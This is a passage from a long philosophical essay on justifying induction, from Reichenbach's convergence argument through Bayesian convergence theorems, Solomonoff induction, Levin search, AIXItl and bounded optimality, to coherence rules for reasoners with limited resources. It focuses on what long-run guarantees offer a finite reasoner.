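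Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, accepted in 1938 that nobody could prove induction reliable. He tried to prove instead that it will work if any method does. He compared its user to a fisherman who doesn't know whether there are fish in the sea but has nothing to lose by taking a net. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Reichenbach thought that a rule of inference is neither true nor false, and that justifying one means showing that it serves its purpose. For induction, he chose the purpose of finding the limits of frequencies.

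Briesen's *In Defence of Science* sets out the argument. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, and let fₙ be the share of heads in the first n tosses. The "straight rule" takes fₙ as its estimate of the limit. If the frequencies have a limit, the straight rule's estimates converge to it, because they are the frequencies themselves. If the frequencies have no limit, no method can find one. The straight rule therefore finds the limit if any method can.

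Suppose the coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, so that the straight rule's estimate is 0.6. Compare a "delayed rule", which gives an estimate of 0.1 until toss one billion and uses the observed frequency after that. If there is a limit, the delayed rule finds it too, so Reichenbach's argument supports both rules equally. Someone who tossed the coin once a second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years to reach the toss at which they agree. In general, the guarantee covers every rule of the form

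estimate = fₙ + cₙ, where cₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

For the delayed rule, cₙ is −0.5 after the 600 heads and zero from toss one billion onwards.

Reichenbach's assumptions also don't imply that 0.1 is a worse estimate than 0.6. If every tenth toss from now on is a head and the rest are tails, the limit is 0.1. The delayed rule will have been right from the start, while the straight rule will need about 50,000 tosses to come within 0.01.

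Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it was simpler, and he also thought it less risky. Briesen adds that rival rules work only because they gradually turn into the straight rule. But a rule's simplicity isn't evidence that it converges quickly, and Briesen doesn't deny that a rival might reach the limit sooner.

### The short run

Lenz and Rescher objected that the straight rule is not really a way of finding anything. After a billion heads in a row the observed frequency is 1, but if every later toss is a tail, the limit is 0. They also complained that people rarely need to know a limit and instead want to predict single events, or frequencies in a finite number of cases. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow should look at today's weather, which has no effect on how often it rains in the long run.

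Salmon (1955), in *The short run*, thought that the significance of the whole theory of probability depended on solving this problem. He took an example from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. A man must draw one card from either of two packs. One has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack. But if a probability of 25/26 is only a frequency in an endless series of draws, it is hard to explain why it should matter to a man who will draw once. Peirce's answer was that a logical person has to care about an unlimited community, whose choices together make up a long run. This gives the man a reason to recommend the mostly red pack as a policy, but hardly explains why he should want it for himself.

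Reichenbach tried to replace the infinite limit with a "practical limit", which a sequence has if its frequency lies within a small margin of some value after a chosen finite time. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz replies that this doesn't rescue Reichenbach's argument. Suppose the chosen time is toss 1,000 and the frequency then is 0.6. The straight rule is certain to give 0.6 by toss 1,000, but a rival rule that gave 0.6 at toss 10 would have been more useful, and Reichenbach's argument doesn't rule out such a rival. The practical limit may also be different if we choose a later time, and a rival may find that value first too.

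Briesen discusses two further problems, both of which arise when a frequency has no limit. The first is that a person who makes no estimate avoids error and so does better than one who uses the straight rule. The only reply Briesen finds is that we have to make predictions to survive, which is a short-run reason. The second is that a soothsayer might still predict each toss of a coin correctly. Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner could notice the soothsayer's success and exploit it, and Schurz has since turned this idea into a theorem.

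In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon (1963) tried to exclude the rival rules by adding two requirements to convergence. Estimates must meet "normalizing conditions", such as adding up to one over all possible outcomes, and they must not depend on the language used to describe those outcomes. The delayed rule breaks the normalizing conditions if it gives 0.1 for both heads and tails. If it gives 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails, it breaks the language requirement, because swapping the two words would swap the estimates.

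Hacking (1965), in *Salmon's Vindication*, doubted that this was enough to justify the straight rule, and an example supports the doubt. Suppose a rule uses only the first toss until toss one billion, estimating 1 for the side that came up and 0 for the other. Its estimates add up to one, it doesn't depend on the names of the sides, and it converges. To exclude it, we must also require that the order of the tosses makes no difference.

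With that addition, however, convergence has no work left to do. Fix the number of tosses, n, and let g(m) be the estimate for an outcome that has occurred m times. Names and order don't matter, so the estimate can depend on nothing but m and n. Now take two outcomes that have occurred a and b times, and describe them as a single outcome. The other estimates stay the same and the total must still be one, so

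g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).

Since g(n) = 1, and we may divide the outcomes as finely as we like, g(m) must equal m/n. This is the straight rule, and it gives 0.6 after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses without appealing to a limit. The estimate comes from the added requirements, which a sceptic can question. For example, order matters for a coin that is wearing down. After a single toss, the same requirements produce an estimate of 0 or 1, which few people would want to bet on. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

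### Never letting go of the truth

Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, defends the tradition Reichenbach belonged to, which Lin calls convergentism. It began with Peirce, who imagined an ancient Greek watching the tide rise every half-day and concluding that it always would. Peirce thought the conclusion was justified because it came from a method that "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin accepts Rudolf Carnap's 1945 objection that such a guarantee places no constraint on what a reasoner concludes in the short run, and responds by requiring the strongest kind of convergence that the problem allows.

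In Lin's example, a person observes ravens one at a time and, after each one, says whether all ravens are black or suspends judgement. Lin assumes that if some raven isn't black, she would eventually find one if she kept looking. Ideally, her method would be right in every possible world after some fixed number of observations. Lin calls this uniform convergence, and no method achieves it, because the next raven might always be the first that isn't black. The observer can achieve pointwise convergence, in which the number may differ from world to world. One way is to say "yes" until she sees a raven that isn't black, and "no" from then on. But she would also converge if she said "no" after the fifth black raven, for no reason, and otherwise followed this rule.

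To exclude this, Lin adds stability, which requires that a method never give up the true answer once it has it. Suppose a reasoner is asked whether all ravens are black, and says "no" after seeing five black ones. In a world where the hundredth raven is the first white one, "no" is true, so stability requires her to keep saying it. Until the hundredth raven, her evidence is the same as in a world where all ravens are black, so she must keep saying "no" there too. The same is true if the first white raven is the thousandth, or the billionth. If all ravens are black, she must therefore say "no" forever, and she never reaches the truth. So a method that is both stable and convergent can never answer "no" on the evidence of black ravens alone. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) looks for a standard that achieves the same result under weaker assumptions.

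Convergence contributes to the argument here, unlike in Salmon's. A person who always says "no" is perfectly stable because she never gives up a true answer, so only the requirement of convergence counts against her. The proof about finite changes doesn't apply to stability, which isn't a limit property because one bad answer can destroy it.

Requiring both stability and convergence still permits a great deal. Someone may suspend judgement until she has seen a billion black ravens, and then say "yes". Her method is stable and converges, so Lin's standard, which forbids her a wrong answer, doesn't require her to give a right one in her lifetime. Someone who knows she will see only a thousand ravens could also say "no" to the end without ever dropping a truth. Lin would reply that the standard concerns what her method would do if she continued, which makes sense without anyone being immortal,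 but the standard still rules out her answer because of observations she won't make.

Lin defends stability on the grounds that Plato admired it and that a justified method should meet the highest standard it can. The argument depends on how the standards are ranked, which Lin leaves partly open. A critic who ranks prompt answers above stable ones could accept the principle and still give different advice.

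Statistical problems require weaker standards, since bad luck can always spoil an estimate. For an urn of black and white balls, Peirce asked only that a large enough sample should very probably give an estimate close to the true proportion. Lin reports that Genin replaced stability, in tests of statistical hypotheses, with the condition that the chance of finding the truth should never fall by much as the sample grows. A similar condition on estimates would not exclude the delayed rule, because its chance of success never falls noticeably. Suppose each toss has the same chance of heads, and we want an estimate within 0.05 of that chance. If the chance is 0.6, the delayed rule is sure to fail until toss one billion and almost sure to succeed afterwards. If it is 0.1, the rule succeeds all along.

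### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that convergence gives us a reason to prefer simple theories now, if we also want to reach the truth by the most direct route. He measures directness mainly by how often a method has to change its answer.

Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle there are, and would see each kind sooner or later. So far she has seen two. If she answers "two" and a third kind appears, she changes her answer once. If she answers "three" and no third kind appears, she must eventually switch to "two", or she would be wrong forever in a world that has only two. A third kind may still appear after that, and she would have to return to "three", making two changes instead of one. A preference for simplicity, known as Ockham's razor, therefore spares her an extra change even if she has no reason to believe that the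 world is simple. Kelly compares it to advice from a local who sends a lost driver to the nearest motorway without asking where the driver is going.

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses this idea to define when someone has inductive reason to believe something. She must be able to settle the question in the limit with as few changes of mind as possible, and no more than she can tolerate. This is a kind of resource limit, but on changes of mind rather than time.

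Convergence is essential to Kelly's argument, because without it the physicist could say "three" forever and never change her mind. But the argument compares worst cases. If she has good evidence that a third kind exists, "three" is probably right today, and someone who has to build a detector this year may care more about being right now than about avoiding a possible second change of mind. If only changes of mind count, she can also do well by saying nothing until a billion observations have passed without a new kind. So Kelly's argument, like Lin's, gives her a reason to avoid some answers now but no guidance on when to start answering.

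### Bayesians who are certain of success

Philosophers regularly use Bayesian convergence theorems to argue that Bayesian learning leads to the truth in the long run, as well as keeping a person's beliefs consistent, according to *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026). Under the usual assumptions, a coherent Bayesian is certain that as evidence accumulates, her probability for a hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This requires that an endless run of evidence would settle the hypothesis and that she can do every calculation along the way.

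This leaves the short run as open as Reichenbach did. Suppose a Bayesian gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of one in a trillion and thinks that, if it is false, the first non-black raven is equally likely to be any of the first billion she sees. After a thousand black ravens, her probability that all are black is still about one in a trillion. Yet she is coherent and certain that she will converge.

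Lin suggests a stricter test, which the statistician David Freedman proposed in 1963. A Bayesian's starting probabilities should lead her to the truth in every world that the problem's background assumptions allow, including any to which she gives no probability. In some curve-fitting problems, this requires a form of Ockham's razor. The Bayesian above fails the test if the problem allows the first white raven to come after the billionth raven, because she gives that a probability of zero and so could never come to believe it. But she can pass by moving a millionth of her probability to later ravens, in shares that shrink towards zero, and she will be just as stubborn for the first thousand ravens.

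She can learn one thing about her position now from the Bayesian theorems. They usually assume countable additivity, which means that if the possibilities on an endless list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Given this assumption, she can pick any level of confidence short of certainty and name a number of observations after which she is that confident of staying close to the truth. Suppose she gives "all black" a probability of 1/2, and gives a probability of 1/4 to the first non-black raven being the first she sees, 1/8 to its being the second, 1/16 to its being the third, and so on. Before seeing any ravens, she can work out that from the tenth onwards her probability for "all black" will be within 0.001 of the truth, unless the first non-black raven comes after the tenth, which she gives a probability of 1 in 2,048.

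Such a date exists, but it depends entirely on her initial opinions. Before seeing any ravens, the stubborn Bayesian is almost certain that she is already within 0.001 of the truth and will stay there. If all ravens are black, she will be badly wrong until the billionth raven. Without countable additivity, there may be no such date. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* describes probabilities that converge to the truth with certainty but for which no such date exists, contrary to Nielsen's 2021 characterisation.

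In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Consider someone who watches an endless string of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it contains only finitely many 1s. She gives half her probability to fair coin tosses and divides the other half among all the strings that end in 0s forever, giving each a positive probability. A long enough run of 0s will raise her probability for "finitely many" above 90 per cent. A suitable run of mixed digits will then bring it below 10 per cent, and another run of 0s will raise it again. A string that goes on like this contains infinitely many 1s, but she never settles on that answer. Whatever she has seen so far, her string could turn out to be one of infinitely many like this, yet coherence requires her to give them a total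 probability of zero.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that this is no objection to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, because they may doubt as strongly as they like that they will converge. For example, a person may give "all black" a probability of one half and think the first non-black raven equally likely to be at any whole number. Each number then has a probability of zero, although together they have a probability of one half. Seeing a thousand black ravens, or a billion, rules out only possibilities to which she gave zero probability, so she still gives "all black" one half. She knows in advance that if all ravens are black, she will never find out.

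The reasoner has gained humility by giving up the ability to learn from black ravens. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) notes that Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage both thought rationality did not require countable additivity, but that many convergence theorems do. Anyone who regards convergence as central to probability therefore can't accept Elga's reply without giving up those theorems. Ruobin Gong and colleagues also show that the "modest" probabilities Elga proposed support deceptive ones, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, and they argue that this is not modesty.

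### Methods that never arrive

Requiring convergence can at least rule out methods that never reach the truth, however long they run. Max Black argued that induction is "self-correcting" only in the sense that it revises its estimates, which a perverse rule also does. Salmon (1957) replied in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* that the two differ in whether they converge to the truth. One perverse rule estimates the limiting frequency of heads as 1 − fₙ, where fₙ is the frequency observed in n tosses. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives 0.4, and if the true limit is 0.6, its error approaches 0.2. This rule converges to the true limit only if that limit is one half, whereas the straight rule, which estimates the limit as fₙ, does so whenever a limit exists.

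A person with time for 1,000 tosses might ask why this should matter to her. Whether a rule converges is no evidence of how well it behaves within a lifetime. Someone could use the straight rule until toss one billion and estimate 0.1 from then on. This rule also fails to converge to the limiting frequency, unless that happens to be 0.1, but for her it is exactly as good as the straight rule.

The perverse rule is different because it uses the same formula at every toss. If the frequency is already near its limit of 0.6 at toss 1,000, the rule is already off by about 0.2, and more tosses won't correct it. So when a rule uses a single formula, its failure to converge can point to a fault that affects her now. If such a rule does converge, she still has to find out how large its error may be after 1,000 tosses.

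## Guarantees that say how fast

A person with time for 1,000 tosses can find out how large the straight rule's error may be if she assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance of heads stays the same. By a standard inequality, the probability that the observed frequency is more than 0.05 away from the true chance after n tosses is at most

2e^(−0.005n).

For 1,000 tosses this is 1.3 per cent. For 100 tosses it is 121 per cent, which is no guarantee at all.

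On the intermediate view, a limit result helps a limited reasoner when it also gives a rate with definite constants, as this inequality does. The inequality implies that the straight rule converges, and she can put in her own number of tosses to see whether the resulting bound is useful to her. A theorem of this kind can still be useless to her if its constants are too large or if the method needs more computation than she has.

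### Averaging the predictions of several methods

The theorem that Schurz developed from Reichenbach's answer about the soothsayer holds without any assumptions about the events, whereas the inequality depends on assumptions about the coin.

A forecaster predicts one event after another. Before each prediction, she can see what m other methods predict. Each event is a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. A prediction scores 1 minus its distance from the event, so if she predicts 0.7, she scores 0.7 on a wet day and 0.3 on a dry one.

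She could copy whichever method has the best record, but she can then do much worse than either method. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and each event contradicts the method she is copying. The events then alternate between 0 and 1, so each method is right half the time, while she is wrong every time.

It is safer to average the predictions, giving each method a weight that grows exponentially with its total score:

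weight after n rounds = e^(η × total score), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

Suppose two methods have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6. After 10 rounds the better one has about 4 times the weight of the other, and after 100 rounds about 108 times. If the better method predicts 0.9 and the other 0.2, the forecaster predicts 0.76 after 10 rounds and 0.89 after 100. When the events alternate, the two methods' records stay almost equal, so her predictions approach 0.5 and she eventually scores about as well as either method.

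Schurz used results from machine learning to prove that, after any number of rounds n,

her average score ≥ the best method's average score − 1.78 √(ln m / n).

Regret is how much worse a method has done so far than the best of the methods it is compared with. With ten methods, her regret per round is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. Guaranteeing at most 0.01 per round takes about 73,000 rounds. For fewer than eight rounds, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing, because regret per round can never exceed 1.

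Adding methods makes little difference to the bound. With a million methods instead of ten, she needs only six times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The list can even grow as she goes, if it grows more slowly than exponentially. But she has to run every method in every round, so each round takes about 100,000 times as much computation with a million methods as with ten.

The formula does not include that computation. If the bettor has ten seconds for each bet and ten methods to run, each method gets one second. She will then do nearly as well as the best one-second method, which may be much worse than the same method with all ten seconds. The guarantee also compares her only with the methods on her list, so if all ten are bad, she may do badly too.

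Even so, the theorem partly answers the complaint that people want to predict a finite number of cases rather than a limit. Suppose she divides a series of tosses into blocks of ten and predicts the share of heads in each block. If she averages the straight rule and the delayed rule, then after 1,000 blocks her average score will be within 0.05 of the better rule's average. The scores can also distinguish the two rules, which Reichenbach's argument could not do, whether or not the frequency of heads has a limit.

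### Averaging every method a computer could run

Solomonoff's predictor applies the same idea to an endless list of methods. Equal starting weights would add up to infinity, so some methods must start with very little weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that this adds only a fixed amount of error.

Suppose a method starts with a weight of w. The mixture gives any sequence of events at least w times the probability that the method gives it, because the method's probability is one of the terms in the average. If losses are measured in bits, a forecaster who gave a probability of 1/8 to what happened loses 3 bits. The mixture's total loss can then exceed the method's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits.

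Solomonoff gave each possible source of data a starting weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K,

plus a constant that does not depend on the source. The error at each step is the gap between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. For a source that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 3,466. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is then at most 0.0035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06. If the source is deterministic, the predictor favours the wrong bit at most about 13,900 times, ever, because each such mistake adds at least a quarter to the total.

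Solomonoff's bound does not determine when the errors happen. A sequence of a billion 0s followed by endless 1s has a short description, but the predictor will almost certainly get the first 1 wrong. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, but a contrived language could add a million bits to a simple source's description, which would raise the bound by about 347,000.

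The bound can also become much weaker when only part of the data follows a pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits can be anything. The predictor learns to predict the repeated bits, but for patterns in general, the bound they prove on its errors grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. They prove a polynomial bound for learning a rule that classifies examples, when the rule runs within a fixed time limit.

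All these bounds concern the amount of data. The computation is impossible, and Sterkenburg's version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no better program could avoid the problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor's squared error on this sequence is at least a quarter at every step. If the sequence takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total error passes 3,466 within about 14,000 steps and keeps growing.

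An obvious response is to consider fewer programs and stop each one after a set time. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running such a predictor on the largest supercomputer of the day, with fifty years of stock prices as data. It would run out of time before it found any useful program that reproduced the prices exactly. Human forecasters smooth the data, discard some of it as noise and accept models that are slightly wrong. Manfred found it hard to fit these methods into a theory as general as Solomonoff's. Theorists have continued to work on time-limited versions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes one that replaces Solomonoff's weights with the probabilities produced by running random programs for only t steps.

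### Running every program at once

Some guarantees bound computation instead of data. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the two primes that multiply to give a certain number. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their answers as they appear. It gives a program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the time, so short programs run fastest. If some program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search takes at most

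2^l × (the program's running time, including the check).

The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the number, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is. The constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. If the 100-bit program took a microsecond, Levin search could take 40 quadrillion years.

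Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this factor with 5. The user supplies any program that does the job, however slowly. Hutter's algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for one that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time. It spends another tenth calculating those time limits for the present input, x. With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the program with the lowest limit so far, first for 1 step, then from scratch for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the program finishes. If some program provably does the job within time t(x), Hutter's algorithm takes at most

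5 × t(x) + d × (the time it takes to calculate t(x)) + c,

where c and d depend on the program but not on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the ordinary method. If a much faster method exists but nobody has discovered it, Hutter's algorithm already runs within about a factor of five of that method's speed on large enough matrices, provided the method can be proved to work.

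"Large enough" depends on c, which Hutter estimates at about

40 × 2^(L+1) × L²,

times a further constant, where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long. Even if the further constant is 1, c is then about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A machine that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. The ordinary method would not take 10³⁰⁹ steps itself until the matrices had about 10¹⁰³ rows. On smaller matrices, the algorithm would almost certainly find no useful proof in time. It would just run the program the user supplied, and take up to five times as long as that program would have taken alone.

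Hutter acknowledges this, and the paper avoids the usual notation for growth rates where possible because that notation treats 10⁴² as a mere constant and so "can be severely misleading". The paper also notes that the search for proofs does not depend on the input, so a user who saves the results spends the time c only once. Better theorem provers might also reduce c. Researchers have used Levin search successfully on some difficult machine learning problems, despite its large factor. So a huge constant in a theorem does not prove that the idea behind it is useless, though the theorem isn't what makes the idea useful.

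Hutter also designed an agent that acts. The ideal version, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast the rewards of its actions and takes the best one, which no computer can do. AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It limits its candidate programs to l bits in length and to time t for each decision. Before it starts, it checks every string of L bits for a proof that some program never overestimates its own expected reward. At each decision, it runs every program that has such a proof and is at most l bits long, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Its estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that fits the limits and has such a proof.

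The preparation takes time proportional to L² × 2^L, and each decision takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 1,000 and t is one second, a decision may take about 10³⁰¹ seconds. AIXItl uses far more time than t to match every agent with a budget of t, so somebody with that budget cannot run it. Nor can she use the theorem to pick out the best of the small programs. AIXItl may also ignore a program that acts well but cannot quickly justify a high estimate.

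Solomonoff's bound does not carry over to agents, however much computation they have, because an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake as a predictor can. Hutter describes a world in which the agent's first choice determines its reward forever. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to 1 point every day and the other to 0, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, in one of the two possible worlds it loses at least half a point a day on average, forever.

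### A machine four times as fast

Russell and Subramanian also allow a constant factor in their definition of asymptotic bounded optimality, but they apply it to the speed of the machine. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of difficulty n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

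where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. They speed up the machine, rather than give the program more time, because the program has to meet deadlines that the environment sets. When the only aim is to get the correct answer as soon as possible, the definition is equivalent to the usual one of an optimal algorithm in complexity theory.

The definition requires only that k and n₀ exist, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". They can calculate k for one construction, a universal program that works for any deadline without being given it in advance. They build it by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on.

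Their example has three rules. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality, or chance of a right answer, of 0.2. The second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. No rule can meet a deadline of 1 second. The 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for deadlines of 8 seconds and above. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule.

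Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. On the ordinary machine, the best strategy is to run the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, which gives a right answer 25 per cent of the time. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. It is right 55 per cent of the time, and whenever the deadline comes, its answer is at least as good as the slower machine's.

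The comparison makes the universal program look better than it is, because most of the gain comes from the faster machine. The best program for that machine would be right 58 per cent of the time. On the ordinary machine, the universal program finishes the 7-second rule only after 11 seconds, so it is right only 16 per cent of the time. The theorem still gives a weak numerical guarantee to someone who can't speed up her machine. The universal program on her machine does at least as well as any rival would on a machine a quarter as fast. In this example, such a rival would be right at most 4 per cent of the time.

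The factor is four only if each program in the sequence is exactly optimal for its deadline. If some are only asymptotically optimal and need a machine 1,000 times as fast, the universal program may need one 4,000 times as fast. Its guarantee then holds only for problems hard enough that every program's own guarantee holds. The universal program also needs a stopping condition. Russell and Subramanian either send it a signal when the deadline arrives or, if they know exactly how time affects the score, give it an aspiration level like Simon's.

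Knowing something about the deadline reduces the factor. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are essentially the only ones that achieve the best possible factor of four when the deadline is unknown. But the reasoner can still choose the length of the first run. Suppose she expects an interruption after 16 seconds. If she starts with very short runs and times them so that an 8-second run ends at 16 seconds, she loses only a factor of two.

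Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that two is the best possible factor for a schedule that also keeps the factor of four if the prediction is wrong. They also point out that the factor of two is fragile. If the interruption comes a moment before 16 seconds, the latest answer is from the 4-second run and the factor is back to almost four. When the reasoner has a probability distribution over deadlines instead of a single prediction, their schedule guarantees an average factor of about 2.77. In the worst case they studied, small errors in the distribution make the factor only slightly worse.

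### A test for such theorems

The earlier argument about finite changes suggests testing any theorem of this kind by asking whether it could still be true if the method produced nonsense, or nothing, until the reasoner's computational budget ran out. If it could, the theorem guarantees her nothing. Otherwise, she should check that her budget is large enough to run the method.

Schurz's theorem passes the test for someone with ten methods and 10,000 rounds, because scoring nothing while the best method averaged 0.8 would break its bound of 0.027. After only five rounds, it fails. If the source is deterministic, Solomonoff's bound of 3,466 allows the predictor to give every bit a probability of one half for 10,000 steps, but not for 20,000. His theorem therefore passes for long sequences, but nobody can run the predictor. Hutter's algorithm fails because it could do nothing for 10³⁰⁹ steps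 without breaking its bound. The bare definition of asymptotic bounded optimality also fails, because it sets no limit on k or n₀. The universal program with a factor of four passes, as long as its component programs are the best for their deadlines.

Theorems about efficient learning can also fail in a less obvious way, because a trick makes almost any slow learner look fast, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) warn in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose a learner takes 2ⁿ steps to process n observations, after which its regret per round is 1/√n. If it waits until 2ⁿ observations have arrived before processing the first n, its computing time is only proportional to the amount of data, and its regret per round still goes to zero. But after a million observations it has used only about 20 of them, and its regret per round is 0.22. To reach 0.01, it would need 2^10,000 observations.

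Kosoy and Pathak exclude this trick by requiring total regret over T rounds to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero. Their learner chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the outcome of the one it chooses. It has a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes only part of the world, and an adversary controls the rest. They chose this setting because an AI system may have to deal with other agents as complex as itself, which it cannot model completely. The learner aims for the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. It runs in polynomial time, and its total regret grows roughly as √T, which no learner can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. Its regret per round therefore shrinks at about the same rate as in Schurz's theorem, but with a factor that depends on the size of the problem.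 They also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a practical version of Solomonoff's idea. Its learner sees a series of items and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. A single algorithm can learn to do this for every process that a program could generate within a given polynomial time limit, provided that the labels follow a fixed rule from a class that is not too complex. The algorithm draws samples from a universal simulator, which imitates all such processes at once. The paper compares this method to Levin search because its guarantee weakens as the true process becomes more complex.

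A useful guarantee can require a very large number of samples. Suppose the simulator differs from the true process by 100 bits, in a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and the learner draws T² samples for T rounds. Ignoring a constant factor, the main term in the bound on regret per round is then 100/log₂ T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off between samples and regret is essentially unavoidable for a learner that can only draw complete samples.

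The learner does much better if it can have the simulator continue from the data already seen. For the simplest classes of rules, the bound on regret per round then falls to about √(101/T), or 0.01 after a million rounds, again ignoring a constant factor. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can continue the universal simulator's samples this way. Voitovych and colleagues show how to do it efficiently for narrower families, such as physical systems that follow linear equations with random noise.

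## Rules for logical beliefs that apply before the limit

Even a finite-time bound usually guarantees nothing for the first few rounds. Some philosophers and computer scientists have looked instead for rules that a reasoner can follow at every stage of its thinking, including the first ten seconds. These rules concern only which beliefs fit the thinking the reasoner has done so far.

### Coherence with what the reasoner has noticed

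Suppose a program is about to print a four-digit number. Claim A is that the number is prime, and claim B is that its digits add up to 12. A reasoner gives A a probability of 0.6 because the programmer is fond of primes, and B a probability of 0.5 because she half remembers an earlier run. She hasn't noticed that A and B can't both be true. A number whose digits add up to a multiple of three is itself a multiple of three, and no four-digit multiple of three is prime.

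The reasoner's probabilities already break the ordinary laws, because two claims that exclude each other cannot have probabilities that add up to more than 1. I. J. Good thought that a theory of probability should allow for people like her. Writing about computer chess in the 1970s, he used the term "dynamic" for a probability that can change through thinking, without any new observation. A chess program's estimate of its chance of winning is dynamic, because it changes as the program searches. When the reasoner notices that A and B exclude each other, at least one of her probabilities should fall, even though the program she is reasoning about still hasn't printed anything.

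Hacking proposed a rule for what she may believe in the meantime, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). She has to be coherent, but only with respect to the implications she has already worked out. As far as she knows, both claims might be true, so she can divide her probability like this:

both 0.3, only A 0.3, only B 0.2, neither 0.2.

These add up to 1 and give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.5, so she satisfies Hacking's rule. Once she notices that A and B exclude each other, she has to immediately reduce the probability of "both" to zero. A logical inductor, by contrast, may keep pricing A at 60 cents and B at 50 for any finite number of days after the proof appears.

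Hacking also pointed out that coherence at each moment doesn't determine how to get from one set of beliefs to the next. His rule permits her to share out the 0.3 in proportion, which gives A 3/7, B 2/7 and "neither" 2/7. It also permits her to decide that her memory of the earlier run was worthless, keep A at 0.6 and cut B to 0.1.

It is hard to establish what somebody has noticed. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, the philosopher Haim Gaifman instead made probabilities relative to a finite set of sentences. A reasoner has to respect an implication only if some proof of it uses no sentences from outside the set. If her set contains just A, B and their combinations, it lacks the sentences needed to prove that A and B exclude each other, so she may keep her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If she adds the sentence "the number is a multiple of three" and the two facts that connect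 it to A and B, the set contains the whole proof, and she has to lower at least one probability. A reasoner whose set contains every step of a proof but who fails to put the steps together breaks Gaifman's rule but not Hacking's.

Even a finite set can take a lot of computation. The number of combinations of true and false grows as fast as the number of entries in the doctor's table, and a reasoner may have to consider a great many combinations to be sure her probabilities are coherent.

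### Treating things as unrelated until an argument connects them

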